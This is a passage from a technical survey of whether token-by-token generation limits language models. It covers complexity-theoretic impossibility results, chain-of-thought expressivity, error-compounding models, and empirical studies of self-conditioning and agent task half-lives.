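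Computing the score of a given text from next-token scores takes work proportional to the vocabulary size times the length of the text. Computing next-token scores from the scores of whole texts takes far more work, because it requires summing over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and texts of 20 tokens, the first figure is 200,000 and the second is 10⁸⁰. A real model would have to approximate those sums, and for some tasks there may be no efficient way to do so.

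Training can produce the next-token predictor without an explicit conversion. If the developers have example texts and the models are unlimited in flexibility, teacher forcing and direct training of an energy-based model both reach their minimum at the distribution that produced the examples. The best next-token predictor for those texts then contains the right soft values, although nobody calculated them. If the developers have a reward instead, reinforcement learning with the KL penalty pushes the autoregressive model towards the energy-based optimum p*. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) had already described such a transfer as "compiling system 2 into system 1", using psychologists' labels for slow deliberation and quick habit.

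That earlier paper also mentions a precedent from linguistics, Optimality Theory, which in the 1990s replaced complicated step-by-step rules for producing linguistic forms with direct statements of what makes a form good. The precedent suggests why the translation may be hard in practice, since a short description of good results can correspond to a very intricate procedure for reaching them. Blondel and colleagues leave open how much harder q is to learn than R, but they say that q has to contain both the local score and the value of all possible futures, even though the network that computes it has no access to later tokens.

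### Approximate scores and very small models

A trained network will get q slightly wrong. Blondel and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the resulting model and the ideal one is at most 2 × T × ε, where T is the maximum length and ε is the largest error in any score in any context. If no score is off by more than 0.001, the divergence is at most 0.2 for texts of 100 tokens and at most 2 for texts of 1,000. They bound the divergence at each step by 2ε, then add up the steps using the chain rule.

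KL divergence is an average of logarithms, and the logarithm of (1 − e)ⁿ also changes in proportion to n, so this linear growth does not refute LeCun's exponential formula. The bound is useful because it relates the quality of whole texts to the accuracy of individual scores. Keeping ε small is a strict requirement, though, because ε is the largest error in any context, including contexts that almost never occur. Blondel and colleagues cite an existing approximation theorem to argue that for any ε above zero, some transformer achieves it. That theorem requires the network's internal vectors to grow with the vocabulary, and it gives no method for finding the right parameters.

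They tested the theory in settings small enough to list every possible text. One had a vocabulary of eight tokens and texts four tokens long, for 4,096 possible texts. Another had four tokens and texts eight tokens long, for 65,536. For each setting they trained two small transformers, an autoregressive one that could see only earlier tokens and an energy-based one that saw the whole text. The smaller networks had 3,633 parameters and the larger ones 76,609. The target distributions were artificial. In some runs a few texts were common and most were rare, and in others almost all the probability could fall on one text.

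Both kinds of model reached the same minimum loss, as the theory predicts. Their losses also stayed close throughout training, which goes beyond what the theory predicts. Once the researchers applied the conversion, the autoregressive model's scores came to match the energy-based model's, except when the target put nearly all its probability on one text. In that case the two distributions converged but the scores did not, because very different scores can all make one text almost certain.

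These results are good evidence that the algebra is right and that ordinary training can find the solution when the problem is tiny, but we can infer little from them about longer texts. The larger networks had more parameters than there were texts, so they could in principle have stored the answer for each one, and the researchers computed the training loss exactly by summing over all texts. Neither is possible for a language model that writes essays.

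### How far the argument reaches

The chain rule refutes one version of the critics' case, the claim that a sequence of single-token choices can't have the statistics of planned text. The novelist is a counterexample. Kuhn's theorem refutes the claim that an agent must fix its whole plan in advance to behave as if it had one. The chain rule applies even if the novelist revises in private, because the probabilities describe the finished text and account for every discarded draft.

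The argument is much weaker against claims about actual networks, and LeCun makes several. Bachmann and Nagarajan object that it concerns only what an autoregressive model could express, and they argue that teacher forcing can fail to teach a model to plan. Blondel and colleagues answer that the minimum of the loss includes the lookahead, so any failure comes from the difficulty of reaching that minimum. Both can be right, because a perfect solution may exist that training never finds.

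In their summary for lay readers, Blondel and colleagues go a little further than their theorem. To explain why chatbots can seem so intelligent, they write that a model that has learned to predict the next word perfectly acts "as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". That is true of a perfect predictor, but no existing chatbot predicts perfectly, so the theorem alone can't explain how intelligent any of them seem. Even a perfect predictor might not plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, since an immense look-up table could write like the novelist without doing so.

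The argument also works equally well for text without any purpose. A program that picks every token by rolling dice has exact next-token distributions, and so does a model that starts on a cake recipe and drifts into discussing the weather. Blondel and colleagues' translation gives each program a score R for which it is the optimal writer. For the dice, R is the same for every text if all texts have the same length. For the other model, R is higher for recipes that drift into the weather. Taking the logarithm of any model's own probabilities produces such a score, so being optimal for some R is no evidence that a model has a goal.

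The plum example isn't empty in this way because we chose the reward first and then worked out what it implied for the article. The goal-directedness measure of MacDermott and colleagues has the same safeguard. To show that a language model pursues a goal, one would have to name the goal before looking at the model's probabilities, then find that its early tokens favor that goal as "a" favors the plum.

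## The case that the next token can be too hard to compute

People who take a third position accept the chain rule and ask how much work it takes to compute the next-token distributions. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) write that the equivalence between generating token by token and generating whole documents "no longer holds when one considers computational efficiency".

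### Writing the product before its factors

Suppose a text consists of two random two-digit primes, the smaller one first, followed by their product. A writer draws 53 and 89, multiplies them and writes "53, 89, 4717". Every token is easy to produce, because the primes are drawn at random and the product takes one multiplication.

Now suppose the product has to come first, as in "4717, 53, 89". Someone who first picks the two primes at random on scrap paper can write this just as easily. But a writer who has only "4717" to work from has to factor it. The next digit must be a 5, so its distribution is simple to state. Finding it by trial division, however, means testing 11, 13, 17 and so on up to 53, the twelfth two-digit prime, which divides 4717 exactly. Both orders describe the same random draws, but without scrap paper, putting the product first requires much more work per token.

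The gap between multiplying and factoring widens as the numbers get larger. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the school method takes 90,000 single-digit multiplications, but nobody knows how to factor the product in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer.

Cao and Vempala prove this for sentences of the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂", where p₁ and p₂ are large random primes and m is their product. A program that draws the primes first can produce these sentences quickly and with exactly the right probabilities. An efficient autoregressive model can't do this, assuming that fast algorithms almost always fail to factor such products. If it could, one could factor m quickly by giving the model the sentence up to "are" and letting it finish. They show that for long enough sentences, the distance between the model's distribution and the correct one is at least 0.99, on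 a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) constructs a similar case without prime numbers and measures how much the order of the text hurts prediction. It uses a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell apart from coin flips. The example text is a 2n-bit output followed by the n-bit seed that produced it. The text contains only n bits of information, because the seed determines the rest.

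If the seed came first, a next-token predictor would have to guess its n bits and could then compute everything else. When the seed comes last, an efficient predictor can do no better than guess the 2n bits of output, so it loses about n bits more than necessary before it reaches the seed. For a 128-bit seed, it would lose roughly 256 bits instead of 128. Mazor and colleagues prove that for long texts the excess is at least (1 − ε)n for any ε above zero, whatever the predictor's design.

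Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers rely on this assumption, but nobody has proved it. Mazor and colleagues also prove a near-converse. If no such functions exist, even in a slightly weaker sense, then one can turn any efficient compression scheme for an efficiently sampled source into an almost equally good next-token predictor. So whether order can make this much difference depends on an open question in cryptography.

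### A next token that solves a logic puzzle

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) give the most general result in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. They count next-token distributions as efficiently computable if a program can compute them for every prefix of up to n tokens in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The program may use stored parameters, as a trained network does, and even a different set for each text length, but the number of parameters must also grow only polynomially. The parameters can come from anywhere, including unlimited training, so the result applies to the best possible model of a given size, whether or not training could find it.

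Their proof uses Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Their example formula is (A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄). We can read it as two rules for a party with four possible guests:

- Ana comes, or Ben stays away, or Cem comes.
- Ana comes, or Dee stays away.

Eleven of the 16 possible guest lists obey both rules. With 100 guests there are about 10³⁰ possible lists. Checking one list takes a single pass over the rules, but every known method for finding a valid list takes exponential time in the worst case.

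Lin and colleagues give a positive weight, which depends only on length, to each text that states some rules and then gives a guest list that obeys them. Every other text gets a weight of zero. Scoring a finished text is easy because it only requires checking the list against the rules, but the first token after the rules is hard to compute.

To see why, we can add a host to the party and change the rules to "either nobody comes, or the host comes and the guests obey the original rules". Each list starts with whether the host comes. In the example, the host comes in 11 of the valid lists, and nobody comes in the other one. All 12 lists have the same length and therefore the same weight, so the probability that the host comes is 11/12. If the original rules had contradicted each other, only the list where nobody comes would be valid, and the probability would be zero. A model that could compute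 this one next-token probability for any set of rules could therefore solve SAT.

SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. P/poly is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time when given a polynomially long "advice" string for each input length. Here, the model's parameters are the advice. Lin and colleagues proved that if P/poly does not contain all of NP, then there are distributions for which a program can score whole texts efficiently but cannot compute next-token probabilities efficiently. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP and also unproved, but complexity theorists widely believe it.

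Under the same assumption, Lin and colleagues prove that no efficient model, even one that uses random numbers, can even approximate all the nonzero next-token probabilities to within any constant factor. They also show that for some easily checked sets of texts, no efficient autoregressive model gives positive probability to exactly those texts. These worst-case results show that any given model fails on some sets of rules, but not necessarily on typical ones. Lin and colleagues leave open how many kinds of text have this problem.

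Discarding drafts can also make the next token too hard to compute. The writer who threw away "an apple" was easy to imitate because there were only three texts. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) considers an efficient autoregressive model whose outputs must pass a quick test. Assuming only that P ≠ NP, it proves that for some models and tests, no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly the texts that pass.

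Even a simple condition on a text's ending can require a lot of computation. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text will end in the word "love", which requires a sum over all texts with that ending. The soft value of "a" in the plum example also came from a sum over continuations, but there were only two. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) distinguishes computing a model's next token, which can take little computation, from conditioning the same model on a property of the whole text, which can be hard.

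### What the alternatives give up

A standard autoregressive model has a compact set of parameters, scores a given text quickly, and generates new texts quickly. Lin and colleagues show that a model can avoid the limitation in their theorem by giving up one of these advantages.

Generating text from an energy-based model is slow because it can require sums over possible texts. These sums also make training harder. In Lin and colleagues' pilot experiments, energy-based models predicted unseen text less well than comparable autoregressive models. Their hybrid model, which multiplies an autoregressive model's probability for a whole text by a learned correction, predicted text slightly better than the autoregressive model alone on all three datasets.

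Models with hidden variables first generate a string that the reader never sees, and then the visible text. For "4717, 53, 89", the hidden string could be the two primes, and generation is fast because the model can look back at them as it writes the visible text. Scoring a visible text can be slow, however, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the hidden strings that could have led to it, and there may be exponentially many. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden tokens add no power if they come after the visible text.

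A model can use a lookup table to avoid a hard computation, but then it is no longer compact. A table with 231 entries covers every product of two two-digit primes, so a model that had memorized it could look up the factors instead of computing them. For 300-digit primes, the table would need about 10⁵⁹⁴ entries. These theorems concern growing lengths because, for any fixed maximum length, a large enough model could store all the answers.

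### Writing the hidden variables down

A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, can serve as the hidden string. A model asked for a product followed by its factors can first write "53 × 89 = 4717" and then copy the numbers into the answer in the required order. Each token is easy to compute from a context that includes the chain. The model no longer has to compute the next-token distribution given the visible answer alone, which is still hard.

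Similarly, the novelist can look up the culprit's name in her private drafts, but an exact imitator that has only the published chapters must work out how likely each possible culprit is, given the clues so far.

### The limit on computation per token

Intermediate tokens also help with LeCun's complaint that a network does the same amount of computation for every token. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the theorems that make this limit precise. Theorists compare one forward pass to a circuit in the class TC⁰. The number of gates in such a circuit, including gates that take a majority vote, can grow polynomially with the length of the input, but the number of layers stays fixed.

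A transformer's fixed number of layers matters for tasks in which each step needs the result of the last. Suppose someone rearranges five cups n times and then asks where each cup ended up. A person can write down the order after every move, which turns the task into n easy steps. A transformer that answers without writing anything down has to combine all n moves within its fixed number of layers.

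*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains small transformers on a mathematical version of this task. It uses 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, so a guess is right one time in 60. Models that learned to write the running result solved the task at every length tested, from 8 to 128 moves. Erasing the written steps before the model answered reduced accuracy to chance. Models without intermediate steps succeeded only on short inputs, though those with more layers could handle longer ones.

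The number of intermediate tokens determines which problems a transformer can solve. The results below assume that numerical precision grows at most logarithmically with the length of the text. Most of them come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) or from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
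|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰, for the usual form of attention |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as tracking the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, those that some program can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can compute |

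The proofs for the longer chains have the transformer simulate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The text serves as the machine's memory, since each token records one step, including the symbol written and the direction moved. To find the symbol at the current position on the tape, the transformer adds up the past moves to work out the position, finds the last token that recorded a visit there, and reads off the symbol written during that visit.

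Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs one token per machine step, but it assumes an idealized form of attention. Later results use models closer to real networks. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T intermediate tokens, even transformers with constant numerical precision can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that low-precision transformers with softmax attention, the kind in common use, can simulate a Turing machine using a number of tokens proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input.

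Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, so the table alone doesn't establish that a transformer gains anything from a polynomially long chain. The claim that no TC⁰ circuit can track the cups is also a conjecture, because it would be false if the two classes were equal. But *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without any such conjecture, that transformers can solve strictly more problems when the number of allowed steps rises from r to r^(1+ε), for any ε above zero and any r at least as large as the input length n. For example, they can solve some problems in about n¹·⁰¹ steps that they can't solve in n.

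Researchers have also found tasks that need long chains. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that multiplying numbers, finding a median, or deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones takes a number of steps at least proportional to the input length. The proof applies to transformers in which each attention head picks out a single earlier position.

All of these theorems concern what a model can do with some setting of its parameters, not whether training finds that setting. He and colleagues therefore also tested open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition math problems from MATH-500 and AIME. Erasing the chain of thought before the answer lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it did.

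These results show that the models' answers depend on what the chain contains, but not that the problems are impossible to solve in a single pass. Nobody knows how well a TC⁰ circuit could do on them, and a model that has learned to answer from a finished chain may do badly without one for reasons unrelated to its depth.

### Problems that are hard for any planner

Some problems that are too hard for a token-by-token model are also hard for people and other kinds of machine. If a user asks for the factors of a 600-digit product of two primes, a mathematician with unlimited scrap paper will probably fail too. LeCun's proposed system would search for an answer with a good score, but to find one it would still have to factor the number. A chain of thought doesn't remove this difficulty either. With polynomially many tokens, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, and most experts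 doubt that factoring is one of them.

We can test whether token-by-token output causes the difficulty by asking whether a writer who is free to draft first could do the task quickly.

| Task with large primes | With a private draft | Left to right, with no draft |
|---|---|---|
| Choose two primes, write them, then write the product | Easy | Easy |
| Choose two primes, write the product, then write them | Easy | Hard |
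| Factor a product that someone else supplies | Hard | Hard |

Only the second task is hard because of the order of the output. Mazor and colleagues' text, with the seed at the end, is hard for the same reason. In the cup task, the moves already come in a convenient order, and the only problem is that the model can't do enough computation. Writing intermediate steps solves both problems.

Lin and colleagues' theorem is less useful for comparing planners, because any method has to solve SAT to find a guest list when someone else supplies the party rules. An energy-based model can score a proposed list quickly, but it still has to find one. The theorem does show that being able to recognize good texts doesn't guarantee being able to write them token by token. The factoring example is better evidence against next-token prediction in particular, because another method can produce the same texts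 quickly.

Ordinary writing also puts results before the choices behind them. A teacher who wants an exercise with a tidy answer picks the solutions 3 and 5 first and then writes x² − 8x + 15 = 0. But a writer who forgot the solutions could easily recover them by solving the equation. The impossibility proofs rely on texts in which recovering the earlier choices is extremely hard, and few texts outside cryptography are deliberately built that way.

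Cao and Vempala's main theorem gives some reason for optimism about long texts. It applies to recurrent networks, an older design that carries an internal state from one token to the next. The theorem shows that minimizing next-token loss can yield a network that, given the opening of a real document, generates k more tokens that pass as genuine on every test of bounded size and running time. The required network size grows only polynomially with k and doesn't depend on the document's length.

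This is consistent with their factoring example, even though a simple test could multiply the two factors and compare the result with m. To adjust the next-token probabilities, their construction sums over all possible continuations of k tokens, and even with only two possible tokens there are about a million of these for k = 20. Their bound on the network's running time therefore grows exponentially with k, which leaves enough time to find the factors by brute force.

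## Whether errors pile up until the text fails

LeCun's formula gives the chance that an n-token answer contains no error as (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per token. The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether real models meet its premises. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three premises: every token has the same error rate, errors are independent, and the text never recovers from an error.

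### A chance of recovery

Dropping the no-recovery premise changes the result most. Miranda's alternative is a process with two states, in which the text is either on track or off track at each step. Suppose an on-track text goes off with probability 0.01, but an off-track text comes back with probability 0.2, for instance because the model notices a wrong sum and corrects it. In the long run, as much probability must leave the on-track state as returns to it. If p is the chance of being on track, then:

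0.01 × p = 0.2 × (1 − p), so p = 0.2 / 0.21 ≈ 0.95

| Tokens written | Chance of never having erred | Chance of being on track now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 200 | 13% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

Both columns describe the same process. A text of 1,000 tokens goes off track nine or ten times on average and stays off for about five tokens each time.

The 95 percent is the relevant figure when a model reasons at length and then gives an answer, because only its state at the end matters. For a proof that a reader will reject over one false line, the chance of making no errors at all matters more. Many tasks fall between these cases. If one error in a hundred is permanent and the model recovers from the others as before, the chance of avoiding a permanent error is about 91 percent over 1,000 tokens and 39 percent over 10,000. This decay is also exponential, but much slower, because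 only permanent errors contribute to it.

In tests, models can be poor at recovering from errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on tool-use tasks from two benchmarks and used a stronger model to mark its errors. On one benchmark 79 percent of runs contained an error, and on the other 96 percent did. The paper reports that the model recovered from 18.7 percent of erroneous steps. This is much worse than in the calculation above, where a 0.2 chance of repair at each step means that the model eventually repairs almost every error. If it only ever repairs 18.7 percent of them, an error rate of 0.01 becomes a lasting error rate of 0.0081, and success at 200 tokens rises only from 13 to 20 percent.

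Stronger models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison in which three older models tried to correct their own answers without outside feedback. GPT-3.5, which was right 66 percent of the time, corrected 26.8 percent of its errors, while the strongest model, which was right 94 percent of the time, corrected only 16.7 percent. One proposed explanation is that a strong model's few remaining errors lie deeper in its reasoning. Assuming that neither model spoils any correct answers, the strongest model still has far fewer wrong answers after correction, about 5 percent against 25 percent for GPT-3.5.

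Outside feedback can make recovery much easier. When a proof checker such as Lean rejects an invalid step, the system can back up and try another. Miranda therefore thinks the important comparison is between autoregressive systems with and without a checker, rather than between autoregressive and energy-based models. Miranda also proposes testing whether the recovery model or (1 − e)ⁿ better fits how success falls with length.

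### Unequal error rates

An average error rate can hide large differences between texts. Suppose a model never errs on the easier half of prompts and has an error rate of 0.02 per token on the rest. The average is still 0.01, but 51 percent of 200-token answers are correct, compared with 13 percent if every prompt had the average rate. At 1,000 tokens, half of the answers are still correct.

Error rates may also differ between the tokens of one text. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and the rest, which grammar and the nearby words largely determine. They propose:

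P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They suggest that k grows more slowly than the text and that e_other approaches zero as context accumulates. If k grows like the square root of n, a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens. With e_key = 0.01 and no other errors, it has a 37 percent chance of being correct, whereas the original formula gives practically zero. If k stops growing, because even a book depends on a limited number of critical decisions, reliability stops falling as the text gets longer.

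This remains a hypothesis. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on a single benchmark. They cite a finding that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, but this doesn't show k grows slowly. If the share stays at 9 percent in longer texts, k is proportional to n, and the decay is still exponential, though about eleven times slower. The other tokens would also have to be correct almost every time, since an error rate of 0.0001 among them would spoil about 63 percent of 10,000-token texts.

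### Length in the theory of imitation learning

A model trained with teacher forcing never trains on its own mistakes, and researchers use the term "exposure bias" for the resulting loss of quality during generation. The same problem occurs in robotics when a machine learns by copying an expert's recorded actions, a method called behaviour cloning. Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions, so theorems about one apply to the other.

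Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe the classic pessimistic result. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that doubling the length of a task can quadruple the expected number of mistakes by a program that imitates an expert. Suppose a program copies a human driver and errs with probability 0.001 at each step along the driver's route. After an error, it is somewhere the driver never went, and in the worst case it drives badly for the rest of the trip. An error can occur at any of H steps and spoils half the trip on average, so the expected number of bad steps is up to about 0.001 × H × H/2. That is 5 bad steps in a trip of 100 steps and 20 in a trip of 200.

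The damage grows only in proportion to length if a single error is easy to recover from and the program learns how to recover. An algorithm called DAgger teaches this by letting the program drive while the expert says what to do in each situation it reaches.

Foster and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests, even without such practice. Their analysis uses the logarithmic loss, which is the one that teacher forcing minimizes. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, the expected shortfall in score is at most:

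8R × ln(2N/δ) / m

Here R is the range of the total score, N is the number of candidate models that training chooses from, m is the number of example texts, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the texts doesn't appear in the bound. Suppose a text scores 1 if it matches the expert's throughout and 0 otherwise. With a million candidates, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the chance of any mismatch is at most about 0.0015, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 100,000.

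The proof relies on the fact that the model's text and the expert's are identical until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same whether one follows the expert's text and checks the model's choices, as in training, or follows the model's text and checks the expert's. So a model that rarely departs from complete training texts will also rarely depart from what the expert would write when it generates text on its own.

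This is consistent with LeCun's algebra, which holds e fixed while n grows. In Foster and colleagues' setting, longer examples also contain more tokens to learn from, so the upper bound on the error rate per token falls as the texts get longer.

The guarantee requires that one of the candidates match the expert exactly and that the number of candidates not grow with length. The second condition is reasonable for transformers, which use the same parameters at every position. The total score must also have a fixed range, because if every token earns its own point, the possible loss grows in proportion to length. For experts who act partly at random, as human writers do, the guaranteed limit on error shrinks more slowly as examples are added. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, cloned programs did as well over long runs as over short ones, or slightly better. Simplified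 tests on text generation gave broadly similar but less clear results.

### When no candidate is exactly right

No real network can match the distribution of human text exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the trained model's error with that of the best available candidate. They measure error as the squared Hellinger distance from the target distribution over whole texts, and they call the allowed ratio between the two errors the approximation factor.

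Next-token training can select the wrong model. Suppose every prompt has one correct answer and training selects between two models. Model A answers perfectly except on the one prompt in a thousand that is in Basque, where it gives each correct token a probability of 1/1,000. Model B gives every correct token a probability of 0.995 in any language. Model A's average loss per token is 0.001 × ln 1,000, or 0.0069, and model B's is −ln 0.995, or 0.0050, so training selects B.

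| Length of answer | Wrong answers from A | Wrong answers from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.1% | 5% |
| 100 tokens | 0.1% | 39% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.1% | 99% |

Model B behaves as LeCun's formula predicts. But model A also writes one token at a time, so token-by-token generation can't be the cause. The cause is the loss, which counts a severe failure on a rare text once for every token, while a reader counts it as one failed text.

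Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for every training objective that adds up separate losses for each token, the approximation factor grows at least in proportion to length in the worst case. Their theorem applies to candidates with separate parameters for each position, which transformers don't have. It also uses an example in which the best candidate's error is only 2⁻ᴴ for texts of H tokens. At 100 tokens that is about 10⁻³⁰, so even an error 100 times as large would be too small to notice. But for the logarithmic loss, they also give an example in which an error of ordinary size grows with length. Under mild conditions, the factor for that loss grows at most in proportion to length.

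A different training method can keep the factor constant. It compares the probabilities that pairs of candidate models assign to whole texts, and limits how much any one text can count, but the search it requires is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant even for a simplified class of autoregressive models. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, extra computation can reduce the factor by any fixed multiple.

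### Models that read their own mistakes

Researchers who measured exposure bias have reached different conclusions. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had models continue both real text and text the models had written. The models did somewhat worse on their own text, but the gap didn't seem to grow during generation. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) compares a model's total error with the minimum it would make if errors didn't accumulate. It finds that errors do accumulate and that perplexity, the usual measure of next-token prediction, doesn't capture this.

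Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task simple enough to separate two causes of decline. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives many five-letter words a number each, between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, which has 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no errors.

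The accuracy of individual turns also fell over time. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its current total, even if that total was already wrong, so carried-over errors couldn't explain the decline. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Small models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history, so length itself caused some of their decline. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, had almost no trouble with an error-free history of that length. But more errors in the history led to more new errors in models of every size, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

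They suggest that models do this because training rewards the most likely continuation of a context. Even a perfect predictor of human text might do the same, since someone who has got the last 20 sums wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. But people who use a model to add numbers want the correct sum, even after earlier mistakes.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that write a chain of thought before each answer. They were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the pattern, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. In models without this training, removing earlier turns from the context also reduced self-conditioning, but asking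 the models to check their answers did not eliminate it.

Reasoning also let models add up many more numbers in one turn. Even DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add more than six without it. GPT-5 used reasoning to add 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. These models are more than a year old and the task is artificial, but the results show that the error rate depends on what the context contains and on whether the model reasons before it answers.

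The error rate can also depend on how much work lies ahead. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of small calculations in which each step uses the previous result. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. The gap was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, which was tested on 48-step and 96-step versions.

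One way to avoid both problems is to give the model each step separately. *LEAD* (2026) finds that isolating the steps improves reliability more than shortening the context alone. Voting among several attempts at each step also helps if their mistakes are independent. If one attempt at a step fails with probability 0.01, a majority vote of three fails with probability 0.0003, which raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps from 0.004 percent to 74 percent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that used decomposition, local error detection and voting to sustain a task of a million steps. But voting doesn't help if a model lacks a fact and makes the same mistake every time, and some tasks don't divide into steps that the model can do in isolation.

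### A half-life for AI agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) looked for compounding errors in longer practical tasks, mostly in software. It used data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which the research organisation METR measured a task's length by how long it takes a human. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per human-minute fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Ord took this fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

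If an agent's failure rate is constant, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Across models, METR found the 80 percent length to be four to six times shorter than the 50 percent length, whereas a constant failure rate would imply a factor of about three.

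Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible formula, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ). The scale s differs between agents. The failure rate stays constant during a task if the shape k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The fitted value of k was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

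The difference matters most when people need high reliability. If an agent completes half of all ten-hour tasks, a constant failure rate implies that it would complete 99 percent of tasks lasting almost nine minutes. With k = 0.6, it would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 31 seconds or less. Ord warned that METR's curve fits slightly better than this formula and puts the task length for 99 percent success about 20 times higher, so the data leave that length very uncertain.

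A falling curve across many tasks doesn't show that the risk falls within any one task. In the example with easy and hard prompts, each prompt had a constant error rate, but the answers that survived longest were mostly to easy prompts, so the average error rate among surviving answers fell with length. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao later proved that curves like the fitted ones are compatible with a constant, falling or rising risk within each task.

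Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant and long tasks are no harder per minute, an agent should complete a one-hour task twice in a row as often as it completes a two-hour task once. If two one-hour successes in a row are more common, the risk rises during tasks. Zhao applied this reasoning to METR's data and found no clear evidence of falling risk. In an older release of the data, the main estimate pointed to rising risk for all five of the strongest models. In a newer release, it did so for nine of ten models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times came from actual trials.

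These estimates also assume that the beginning of a long task is as easy as a short task, which was false in Zhao's experiment with 24 and 48 steps. Agents may therefore fail more on long tasks because errors build up or because long tasks are harder from the start, and it is usually impossible to tell which from records of only final success or failure. Zhao recommends that benchmarks also record whether each attempt is still correct at fixed points.

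### Training on the model's own output

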